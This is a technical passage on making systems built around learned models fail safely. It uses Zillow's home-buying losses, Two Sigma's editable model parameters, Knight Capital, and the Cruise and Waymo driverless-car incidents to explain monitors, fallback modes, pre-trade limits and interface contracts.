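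The usual remedy for the curse is to pull each forecast towards a typical value before choosing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. In the simplest version,

adjusted forecast = m + [s² / (s² + σ²)] × (forecast − m)

where m is the average true return, s is how much true returns vary between shares, and σ is the forecast's error. This is the Kalman filter's update, with m as the earlier estimate. If s equals σ, the formula halves each forecast's distance from the average. In the five-share example true returns don't vary at all, so s is zero, every forecast becomes 1%, and the program rightly buys nothing. The method needs an honest σ. If the team understates it, too much of the error survives.

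An easy test is to compare forecasts with outcomes only for the options the program chose. In the example, the average error is zero over all five shares but 1.5 percentage points over the two bought.

### How Zillow's estimates became offers

A home buyer faces a second kind of selection, because the seller also chooses whether to accept the offer. Zillow runs property websites in the United States and publishes the *Zestimate*, a learned model's estimate of what a home is worth. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and sold them again. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close Zillow Offers.

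Much of what is public about how Zillow set its offers comes from a shareholder lawsuit whose allegations Zillow disputes. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises them. According to the shareholders, an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts set the offers together at first. After falling behind its competitors, Zillow started "Project Ketchup", in which purchasing managers added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's price. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand explained the growth, and didn't mention the overlays.

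According to an earlier ruling in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow* (2022), Zillow also began using the Zestimate as an initial offer in some markets in February 2021, without involving a pricing expert. The Zestimate had given website visitors a rough idea of a home's value, but Zillow might now have to pay that amount for the home.

Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the manual adjustments as a way to make the pricing algorithms more accurate. The 2024 ruling allowed the shareholders to sue as a group, and an appeals court upheld it in September 2025. In August 2026, Zillow was still asking the Supreme Court to review the appeals court's decision, according to its *Cert Reply Brief* (2026). Neither ruling decides whether the allegations are true.

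### What Zillow lost

Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in its closure announcement, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought, but Zillow's calculation also counted renovation and selling costs, so overpayment explains only part of it.

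Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes in the fourth quarter, but later reported that the losses were smaller than expected. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, lists $407.9 million in write-downs for the year. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax. Write-downs made up less than half of that loss, and the segment had already lost $320 million in 2020, so the business might have struggled even with perfect forecasts.

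### Who accepts an offer that is too high

The annual report gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that weren't. If errors on individual homes are random, they largely cancel out across many purchases, so even a 7.26% median error would be compatible with the company's aim of staying within 2% of breaking even. If the errors also follow a bell curve, that median implies a standard deviation of about 10.8% for a single home, which shrinks to about 0.1% for the average of 9,680 independent purchases.

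It doesn't shrink if sellers choose which offers to accept. Homeowners know about the damp cellar and the noisy neighbours, and they can compare an offer with what a local agent thinks. Suppose that Zillow makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $400,000. Half the offers are 7% too high and half are 7% too low. Ten owners accept, nine with high offers and one with a low offer:

average overpayment = (9 × $28,000 − 1 × $28,000) / 10 = $22,400, or 5.6%

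Although the offers are right on average, the buyer overpays on average for the homes it acquires, by more than a 5% margin would cover. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that algorithmic home buyers earned a spread of 5%. Columbia Business School's *Future residential real estate transactions* draws on the same research to argue that a valuation error just above 5% can attract enough owners of problematic or overpriced homes to make a home buyer's market share collapse.

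The example's acceptance rate is close to Zillow's. On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it. A rate this low allows strong selection, although many owners may have refused for reasons unrelated to price.

### Competing explanations

Zillow said it ended its home-buying business because house prices had become too hard to predict. The business needed accurate forecasts three to six months ahead. Its margin per home went from a profit of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. In a letter quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow told shareholders that its forecasts had been both too high and too low, by much more than it had "modeled as possible".

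An unexpected rise or fall in the whole market is the best explanation for the swing. It makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, so buying more homes doesn't average out the error. Overbidding and seller selection can only lower profits, so neither explains why the second quarter went much better than planned.

The overlays could still have made the later loss far worse. An overlay of 7% on a $400,000 home is $28,000, more than the 5% margin. The shareholders also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and the amount of work it gave them, so contractors turned jobs down and unsold homes piled up. Zillow confirmed the backlog but blamed shortages of labour and supplies, along with its own planning. Whatever the cause, if a renovation is delayed by two months, Zillow has to forecast the home's price two months further ahead.

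Both sides tend to overlook position sizing, which here means how many homes Zillow bought. According to the complaint, Zillow had told investors it was aiming for 5,000 homes a month, a target that didn't depend on how reliable its forecasts were. Its borrowing under credit lines, mostly used for homes, rose from $987 million to $2.67 billion in the quarter before the closure. With the same bad forecasts and half as many purchases, Zillow would have had roughly half the write-down.

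Comparing the algorithm's price for each home with what Zillow paid and what it eventually sold the home for would do much to settle the argument. If the algorithm's price was close to the sale price, the algorithm was sound and the overlays caused the losses.

### Two Sigma's editable parameters

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses learned models to forecast the prices of shares and other securities and trades on the forecasts for its clients. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates such firms, issued an order about how Two Sigma stored its models.

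A model consists of code and *parameters*, the numbers that training produces. Two Sigma had kept both in a file that staff could change only through a controlled process. Machine-learning models eventually had too many parameters for that file, so the firm moved the parameters to a database, which many employees could overwrite. The code still went through review, but anyone with access to the database could change a model's forecasts without changing the code. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), the SEC found that Two Sigma took four years to address the problem after staff raised it.

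The order describes an accidental overwrite in May 2022 and a series of deliberate ones that changed 14 models. Because of the deliberate changes, some funds made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and other clients' funds and accounts made about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the shortfall.

In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, the modeller it holds responsible, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud and money laundering. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he changed models so that they effectively copied other models' forecasts, while telling the firm that the forecasts were unique. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* also alleges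 that he made the changes after the firm had approved the models, and that the firm paid him about $23 million for one year based on those models. The office described him as a fugitive at the time.

Wu has denied responsibility. In a court filing of December 2023, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. No court had tested either account when the charges came out. In both accounts, one person could change a model that was trading clients' money and nothing stopped the trades, which is the most important point for the design of such a system.

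### How a copied forecast enlarges a position

Copying a good forecast sounds harmless, and each copy may be as accurate as the original. The trouble comes when code adds them together. Trading firms often apply *decorrelation*, which subtracts from each forecast whatever the others already contain. A simple version for two forecasts, A and B, is

combined forecast = A + (B − c × A)

where c is the share of B's signal that is already in A. This formula is an illustration and does not appear in the SEC's order. Suppose both models forecast a return of 1%, they share 90% of their signal, and the firm holds $100 million for each percentage point of combined forecast.

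| Correction c | What B adds | Combined forecast | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% | $110 million |
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | $200 million |

Setting one parameter to zero nearly doubles the position, though neither model has learned anything new. B also appears to contribute ten times as much as before, so its designer would look much more valuable.

Testing either model's accuracy would find nothing wrong. Validating the market data before it reached the models wouldn't help either, because the data was correct. Two Sigma also couldn't have relied on watching its total profit to detect the problem, since the gains in the real case exceeded the shortfalls by more than $235 million. A larger position makes more money when the forecast is right, but it also exposes clients to risks they never agreed to. The shortfalls fell on different clients from those who gained.

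One effective check would be to compute a *fingerprint* of a model's parameters when somebody approves the model. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any parameter does. Before using the model, the trading program would compare its current fingerprint with the stored one, and would not run if they differed. This works equally well against accidents and fraud, as long as the people who can edit the parameters can't edit the stored fingerprint.

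### What pre-trade limits catch

The last step in the chain is a set of rules that can block an order before it reaches an exchange. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have such rules. Their systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is out of bounds, and orders that look like duplicates.

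EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. A strategy that has repeated a set number of times must stop until a designated person switches it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

These limits are good at stopping errors of scale. If a program sends 100,000 shares where it meant $100,000 worth, and the shares cost $85 each, the order is worth $8.5 million and a limit of $1 million blocks it. The enlarged position in the decorrelation example is another matter. Suppose the program buys it in pieces of $100,000, and the limits are these:

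| Limit | Intended position | After the correction is lost | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per order | 1,100 orders of $100,000 | 2,000 orders of $100,000 | No |
| Price within 5% of the last trade | Normal prices | Normal prices | No |
| $1 billion of total exposure | $110 million | $200 million | No |

A forecast with the wrong sign would also pass limits on order size and price, because the program would sell what it should buy in normal amounts and at normal prices. An upper limit also can't catch a position that is too small, which may cost a client as much as one that is too large.

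The rules also differ in whom they cover. Rule 15c3-5 applies to the broker, who sees an investment firm's orders but not the forecasts behind them, and so can't tell whether a $200 million purchase was a mistake. The EU rules come closer to addressing Two Sigma's problem, because they require a person designated by senior management to review any material change to a live trading system beforehand. That would help only if the firm treated an edit to a database as a material change. Neither set of rules applies to buying houses, so Zillow had to set its own limits.

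### Knight Capital as a contrast

The best-known failure of pre-trade limits involved only conventional software. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital was using new order-routing software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders activated. The function kept sending orders to the market because it did not register when customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

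Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and the SEC later penalised Knight for breaking it. Among other things, Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders that had entered it. Such a check is easy to write because the right answer is known exactly. If a customer asks to buy 1,000 shares, the router should buy 1,000.

Code that receives a forecast has no such number to compare it with. The firm can only guess how large a reasonable position might be and set the limit somewhat above that. In the decorrelation example, a limit of $150 million would have stopped the $200 million position, but it would also have stopped the intended $165 million position on a day when both models correctly forecast 1.5%.

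## Override rules, monitors and fallback modes around a model

If a check rejects the planner's command in a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car is still moving, so other code has to drive it. A broker's limit check doesn't need this kind of fallback, because nothing happens after it rejects an order.

### Simple code that can take over

The usual arrangement is the *simplex architecture*, in which a *decision module* switches between a complex controller that performs well but cannot be verified and a simple, verified controller that is safe but performs less well.

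*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. Verified code lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or remove any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

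No such test exists for a steering command, because code usually can't tell whether a command is right. It's easier to check whether the simple controller could still recover the vehicle afterwards, so the decision module checks that. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

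For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the test might be

d > v × Δ + v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed, Δ the time until the next decision and a the braking rate. At 20 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the right-hand side is 2 + 28.6 = 30.6 metres. The complex controller can keep driving at 35 metres, but at 30.6 the simple one must brake. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it.

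The takeover depends on three conditions:

| Condition | In this car | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A correct view of the state | d and v are accurate | The detector misses the obstacle, so the road looks clear |
| Enough time | Braking begins by 30.6 metres | The decision comes late, or the road is icy |
| A safe state to reach | Standing still | The car stops on a railway crossing |

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as its safe state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simple controller and the decision module must also run correctly, because the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

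More cautious braking assumptions make the simple controller interrupt more often. If engineers can count on only 5 m/s² of braking, the takeover distance grows from 30.6 to 42 metres. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these interruptions by computing the safe region for the current situation and choosing among several simple controllers. In their tests, this approach protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

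The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the model. An *unlatched* design returns it as soon as the state looks safe, which can make control switch back and forth. A *latched* design waits for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

Suppose the simplified car has a monitor that reads the tracker's list of objects and rejects any path that would hit one. The monitor can catch the planner's mistake if it steers towards a pedestrian on the list. But if the detector missed the pedestrian, the pedestrian isn't on the list, and the monitor approves the path.

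A second detector helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose each misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. If the second misses half of the pedestrians the first misses, perhaps because both were trained on the same images, this happens 1 time in 200, or 50 times as often.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier simplex designs for vehicles didn't address gross failures of perception. They looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe. In each, the driving software either failed to detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path or disregarded it. Four crashes are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that checking the planner alone isn't enough.

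Their design adds a separate obstacle check that uses conventional geometry. It groups laser measurements into solid objects and doesn't classify them, because a car needn't know what something is to avoid hitting it. This also removes the problem of changing labels. The team could then state what the check will detect, in a form such as

y ≥ a × x + b

where y is an obstacle's height, x its distance, and a and b constants that depend on the laser sensor. With invented values of a = 0.005 and b = 0.05 metres, the check detects a 30-centimetre obstacle from up to 50 metres away. Combined with the braking formula, that limits the car to about 25.8 m/s, or 58 mph. Nobody can derive a speed limit like that from a neural network's average accuracy.

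The guarantee holds only under the stated constraints. The team assumed that data always arrives on time and intact. They tested the whole design in simulation with artificial detection faults. If the main detector uses the same laser sensor, dirt on that sensor could still blind both.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that can stop the car will sometimes stop it for nothing. Suppose it wrongly reports an obstacle in 1 of every 10,000 pictures, at ten pictures a second:

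10 × 3,600 / 10,000 = 3.6 false stops an hour

An accuracy of 99.99% is far too low for the monitor. If a real emergency comes once in 1,000 hours of driving, the car makes 3,600 false stops for each necessary one. To limit false stops to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor can be wrong about at most 1 in every 36 million pictures.

Requiring the alarm to last a full second removes most false stops. Errors aren't independent, so ten in a row are more likely than they would be by chance alone. If 3.6 separate false alarms begin each hour and one in twenty lasts a second, there are 0.18 false stops an hour, or one every five and a half hours. But at 44 mph the car travels about 20 metres during that second. Uber accepted the same delay to reduce false stops when it used one-second action suppression at nearly the same speed.

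A compromise is to brake gently while the check runs. A car travelling at 44 mph that waits a second and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 47 metres. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that second, it stops in 41 metres, and a false alarm causes only a mild slowdown.

Adding a second monitor still leaves a trade-off between false stops and missed hazards. If either monitor can stop the car, false stops roughly double, but if both must agree, the car fails to stop whenever either one misses a hazard.

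The right balance between missed and needless interventions depends on who is in control otherwise. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters, takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its designers still ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The opposite balance suits a lift door, because reopening needlessly delays people by a few seconds, while closing on someone can injure them.

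### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) published the analysis with parts blacked out.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent gives these times:

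| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
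| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's software correctly detected a collision. It then chose a response based partly on which side of the car was hit, which it worked out from tracking data from just before contact. At that moment the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

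For a side impact, the rule called for an "outermost lane stop" rather than the more drastic emergency stop. Cruise had designed this response to get cars out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause of this second movement and the map error a contributing factor. If either the impact location or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was. The rule sensibly treated unidentified objects as pedestrians, so a missing label made no difference, but there was no similar precaution for an uncertain position.

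A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. The car stopped only because the software treated this mismatch as a malfunction. The wheel sensors could detect a problem that the perception system had missed because they didn't depend on that system. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

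Koopman's main criticism is that the car moved again after a twentieth of a second without waiting for help. Remote staff connected within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. A latched stop, which only a person could release, would have prevented the dragging but left the car blocking a lane. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen otherwise because its stalled cars had drawn heavy public criticism. He also notes that "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

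The first impact is more disputed. Exponent concluded that it may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. But Exponent also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, and the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that point, so the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation. Exponent's argument that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing.

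Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November. It told NHTSA that the collision detection system could make a vehicle pull over when that "is not the desired post-collision response".

### Waymo's competing rules

A car's rules can also conflict when nothing has gone wrong with the car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

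Waymo's software has a feature that avoids blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If the software detected that a waiting car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, it could move the car on. The feature already existed when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes wrongly detected that a car was blocking someone.

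Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method is a learned module, but the failure has the same form as one caused by pairing a new model with an old threshold. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated the cars between 5 and 17 November so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus.

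Reversing a priority can create a new conflict, for example if an ambulance needs the space where the car is waiting. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and testing each rule alone covers none of those pairs.

The freeway recall also involves priorities, but less clearly. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that cars could enter construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" because they didn't recognise the zone. The first cause is a wrong choice between two hazards, and the second may be an ordinary model error. On six occasions in April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they hadn't recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo gives both explanations for these cases without separating them.

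The remedy addressed both by improving recognition, ranking construction zones higher among freeway hazards, and making cars slow down if they might be in one. All 3,871 affected vehicles had it by 29 June. It evidently didn't solve the whole problem, because in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had banned robotaxis from freeways days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

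On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads, and leaves the cause blank. The cause could be a rule against stopping in fast traffic, or it could be a threshold for water depth, which would have nothing to do with priorities between rules.

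As an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. This is crude, but it doesn't rely on the car's software to assess the water. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

### How often the cars crash

These incidents are a small part of a large amount of driving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) puts the company's driverless experience at more than 100 million miles. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance, but the comparison is its own and depends on which human drivers it counts as comparable.

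Cruise had much less data. According to the company, the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. With only one injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

A low crash rate doesn't prove that a particular rule is safe. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it didn't affect Waymo's crash figures. If passing stopped buses does endanger children, the figures will show it only after a car has hit a child. Traffic citations and near misses give an earlier warning.

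### The San Francisco power cut

A fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power outage. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. It didn't report how many cars got stuck or for how long.

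Suppose 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 a minute. Cars rarely wait long at 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes. Staffing for the average request rate fails because one power cut makes hundreds of cars send requests at the same time.

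Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. It then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks at those junctions.

### Failing open, closed or stale

The Cruise car should have stayed put after its collision, whereas the Waymo cars at dark signals mostly needed to keep going. When a model or its monitor fails, a system can *fail open* (continue without the failed component), *fail closed* (block the action or stop) or *fail stale* (keep using the last good output or state).

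| Mode | Suits | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Stopping does more harm than going unchecked, or a capable person is in control | Auto GCAS stays off if a system it relies on fails, and the pilot keeps flying | Nothing catches the next error |
| Closed | A wrong action could be severe, and waiting is cheap | A lift won't move if its doors may be open | Many systems may stop at once |
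| Stale | The value changes slowly | A car keeps using yesterday's map of a junction | The world changes before the value expires |

The same car may need to reuse old data, continue without a failed component, or stop, depending on the fault. It can keep using an old map for a day, but a traffic light that was green ten seconds ago may now be red. The car should keep driving if its music recommender fails, but stop if it detects a brake fault.

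A fallback mode must also produce a result that the receiving code can handle correctly. When Cloudflare's older proxy kept running with a bot score of zero, some customers' rules blocked real visitors as bots.

If the harms can be measured in money, a programmer can calculate whether failing open or failing closed is better. Suppose a fraud detector goes offline. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs $500, and blocking a good one costs $2. If q is the share of payments that are fraudulent, failing open (allowing every payment) costs q × $500 per payment on average, and failing closed (blocking every payment) costs (1 − q) × $2.

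| Share of fraud | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $5.00 | $1.98 |

The two costs are equal when about 1 payment in 250 is fraudulent. Failing open is cheaper below that rate, and ordinary traffic may be well below it. But if criminals can knock the detector offline, they will send their payments while it is down, and the share of fraud could then be far higher than on a normal day.

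## Specifying and testing the combined system

Monitors and fallback modes limit the damage after something goes wrong. Engineers can prevent some failures by writing down what each component needs from the others and then testing the components together.

### A contract for the detector

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, give the standard formal definition of a contract. A *behaviour* is a complete record of what happens in a system, such as every picture, detection and braking command on one drive. A component is the set of behaviours it allows, and connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair

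C = (A, G)

where A contains the behaviours that meet the assumptions and G those that meet the guarantees. A component M fulfils the contract if

M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E ⊆ A

In other words, the guarantees must hold whenever the surroundings meet the assumptions. If the surroundings break an assumption, anything may happen.

For the detector in the simplified car, the terms might be these (the numbers are invented):

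| Item | Term | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid conditions (assumed) | Daylight without fog or snow, camera 1.45 to 1.55 metres above the road | Partly, with a light sensor and a tape measure |
| Input timing (assumed) | A new picture every 0.1 seconds, give or take 0.005 | In code, on every picture |
| Range | Score from 0 to 1, distance from 0 to 80 metres, never NaN | In code, on every output |
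| Unit | Metres from the centre of the front bumper | By placing an object at a measured distance |
| Output timing | Stamped with the moment the camera took the picture, delivered within 0.08 seconds | In code for the delay, by filming a clock for the stamp |
| Calibration | Of the detections scored between 0.6 and 0.7, 60% to 70% are real | Only by counting over many labelled pictures |

No single output can violate the calibration term, so code can't enforce it by rejecting bad values. The valid conditions are also hard to check, because the car may need another learned module to recognise fog.

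Two contracts fit together if the guarantees on one side imply the assumptions on the other. If the tracker assumes delivery within 0.05 seconds, engineers can find the mismatch with the detector's 0.08 before anyone drives the car. The same logic covers replacements. A new detector with contract (A′, G′) can safely take the place of an old one with contract (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∪ not-A′ ⊆ G ∪ not-A

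The new detector must work in all the conditions where the old one did, with guarantees at least as strong. A more accurate detector fails the first requirement if it works only when the camera is within 1 centimetre of its intended height and the old one tolerated larger errors.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interface doesn't preserve the meaning of the data. For example, if the detector measures distance from the camera and the tracker measures it from the bumper, their contracts may match because both specify metres, but every distance will be wrong by the length of the bonnet.

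For learned perception, some researchers use a looser kind of guarantee. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a *perception contract*, which specifies a set M(x) of outputs that the perception module may produce for each true state x. The real outputs must stay inside that set, at least in some stated range of environments, and the controller must keep the system safe for every output in the set. Suppose a car must brake when an obstacle is 30.6 metres away, and M(x) allows the detector to overstate distances by up to 2 metres. The car must then brake at a reported 32.6 metres. Researchers have built such sets from data for lane keeping and automated landing. These sets are only as trustworthy as the data, but they give the controller's designer a definite number to work with.

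### Misses that come in runs

A guarantee can also have the right number in the wrong form. Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in at most 1% of pictures, and the tracker loses the pedestrian when the detector misses three or more of five pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. (The 10 is the number of ways to choose three pictures out of five.) If the misses are fully correlated, the detector misses either all five pictures or none, and the chance is 1 in 100. Both detectors meet the 1% guarantee.

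Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Suppose each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next picture, with the overall miss rate still at 1%. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences with at least three misses gives about 1 in 200.

| Pattern of misses | Chance of losing the track in five pictures | Lost tracks per hour with a pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 | 0.07 |
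| Half continue into the next picture | 1 in 200 | 36 |
| All five or none | 1 in 100 | 72 |

The last column treats an hour as 7,200 separate half-seconds. Moderate correlation causes most of the harm, so a team that has measured only the 1% figure knows almost nothing about how often the tracker will fail.

The remedy is to write the guarantee in the tracker's terms, for example that the detector misses three or more of five consecutive pictures in at most 1 of 10,000 half-seconds. If a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The team therefore needs 30,000 half-seconds without a failure, or a little over four hours of labelled pictures. The pictures should come from many different encounters, since neighbouring half-seconds are correlated too. How strict the guarantee must be depends on the tracker, as Deglurkar and colleagues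 found with their runway system.

Correlation also matters when engineers combine contracts. If one contract holds with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to combine test results. It doesn't require contracts to fail independently. If two contracts each hold 99% of the time, both hold together at least 98% of the time, and ten such contracts all hold at least 90% of the time. These guarantees are pessimistic. If the ten contracts did fail independently, all ten would hold 90.4% of the time, so the difference here is small, but for ten contracts at 80% the rule guarantees nothing.

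### What teams don't tell each other

Somebody has to know a contract's terms before anyone can write them down. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 20 practitioners about cases in which one group made a wrong assumption that another group could have corrected. The groups were the data scientists who build a model, the software engineers who connect it to a larger system, and the operations staff who run it. The interviews produced 140 mismatches, which the researchers traced to 232 pieces of missing information:

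| Subject of the missing information | Share | Most common gap |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% | Test cases and specifications (equally common) |
| The environment where it runs | 16% | Measurements and logs from live use |
| Its task and purpose | 15% | The business goal |
| The raw data | 10% | How and when somebody collected it |
| The development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools |
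| The data in live use | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data |
| The training data | 6% | How somebody prepared it from the raw data |

One software engineer could never get a description of the model's components or a reasonable test to run on them. Others received test data, but it included no faulty inputs and gave exact expected values instead of the acceptable ranges that a learned module needs.

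The 31 people in a follow-up survey rated the format and meaning of live data as the most important thing to share. For information about the trained model itself, data scientists gave the highest ratings to evaluation results, while software engineers gave them to test cases, known limitations and the meaning of the model's outputs. The differences were small and the survey included only ten software engineers, so this is weak evidence that the two groups' priorities conflict. The interviews are more useful as a checklist.

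Lewis and colleagues planned to turn the list into *machine-readable descriptors*, files that record facts about each part of a system in a fixed format. A program could then test for a mismatch with a formula. For the simplified car, one formula might be

picture interval in training = picture interval in use

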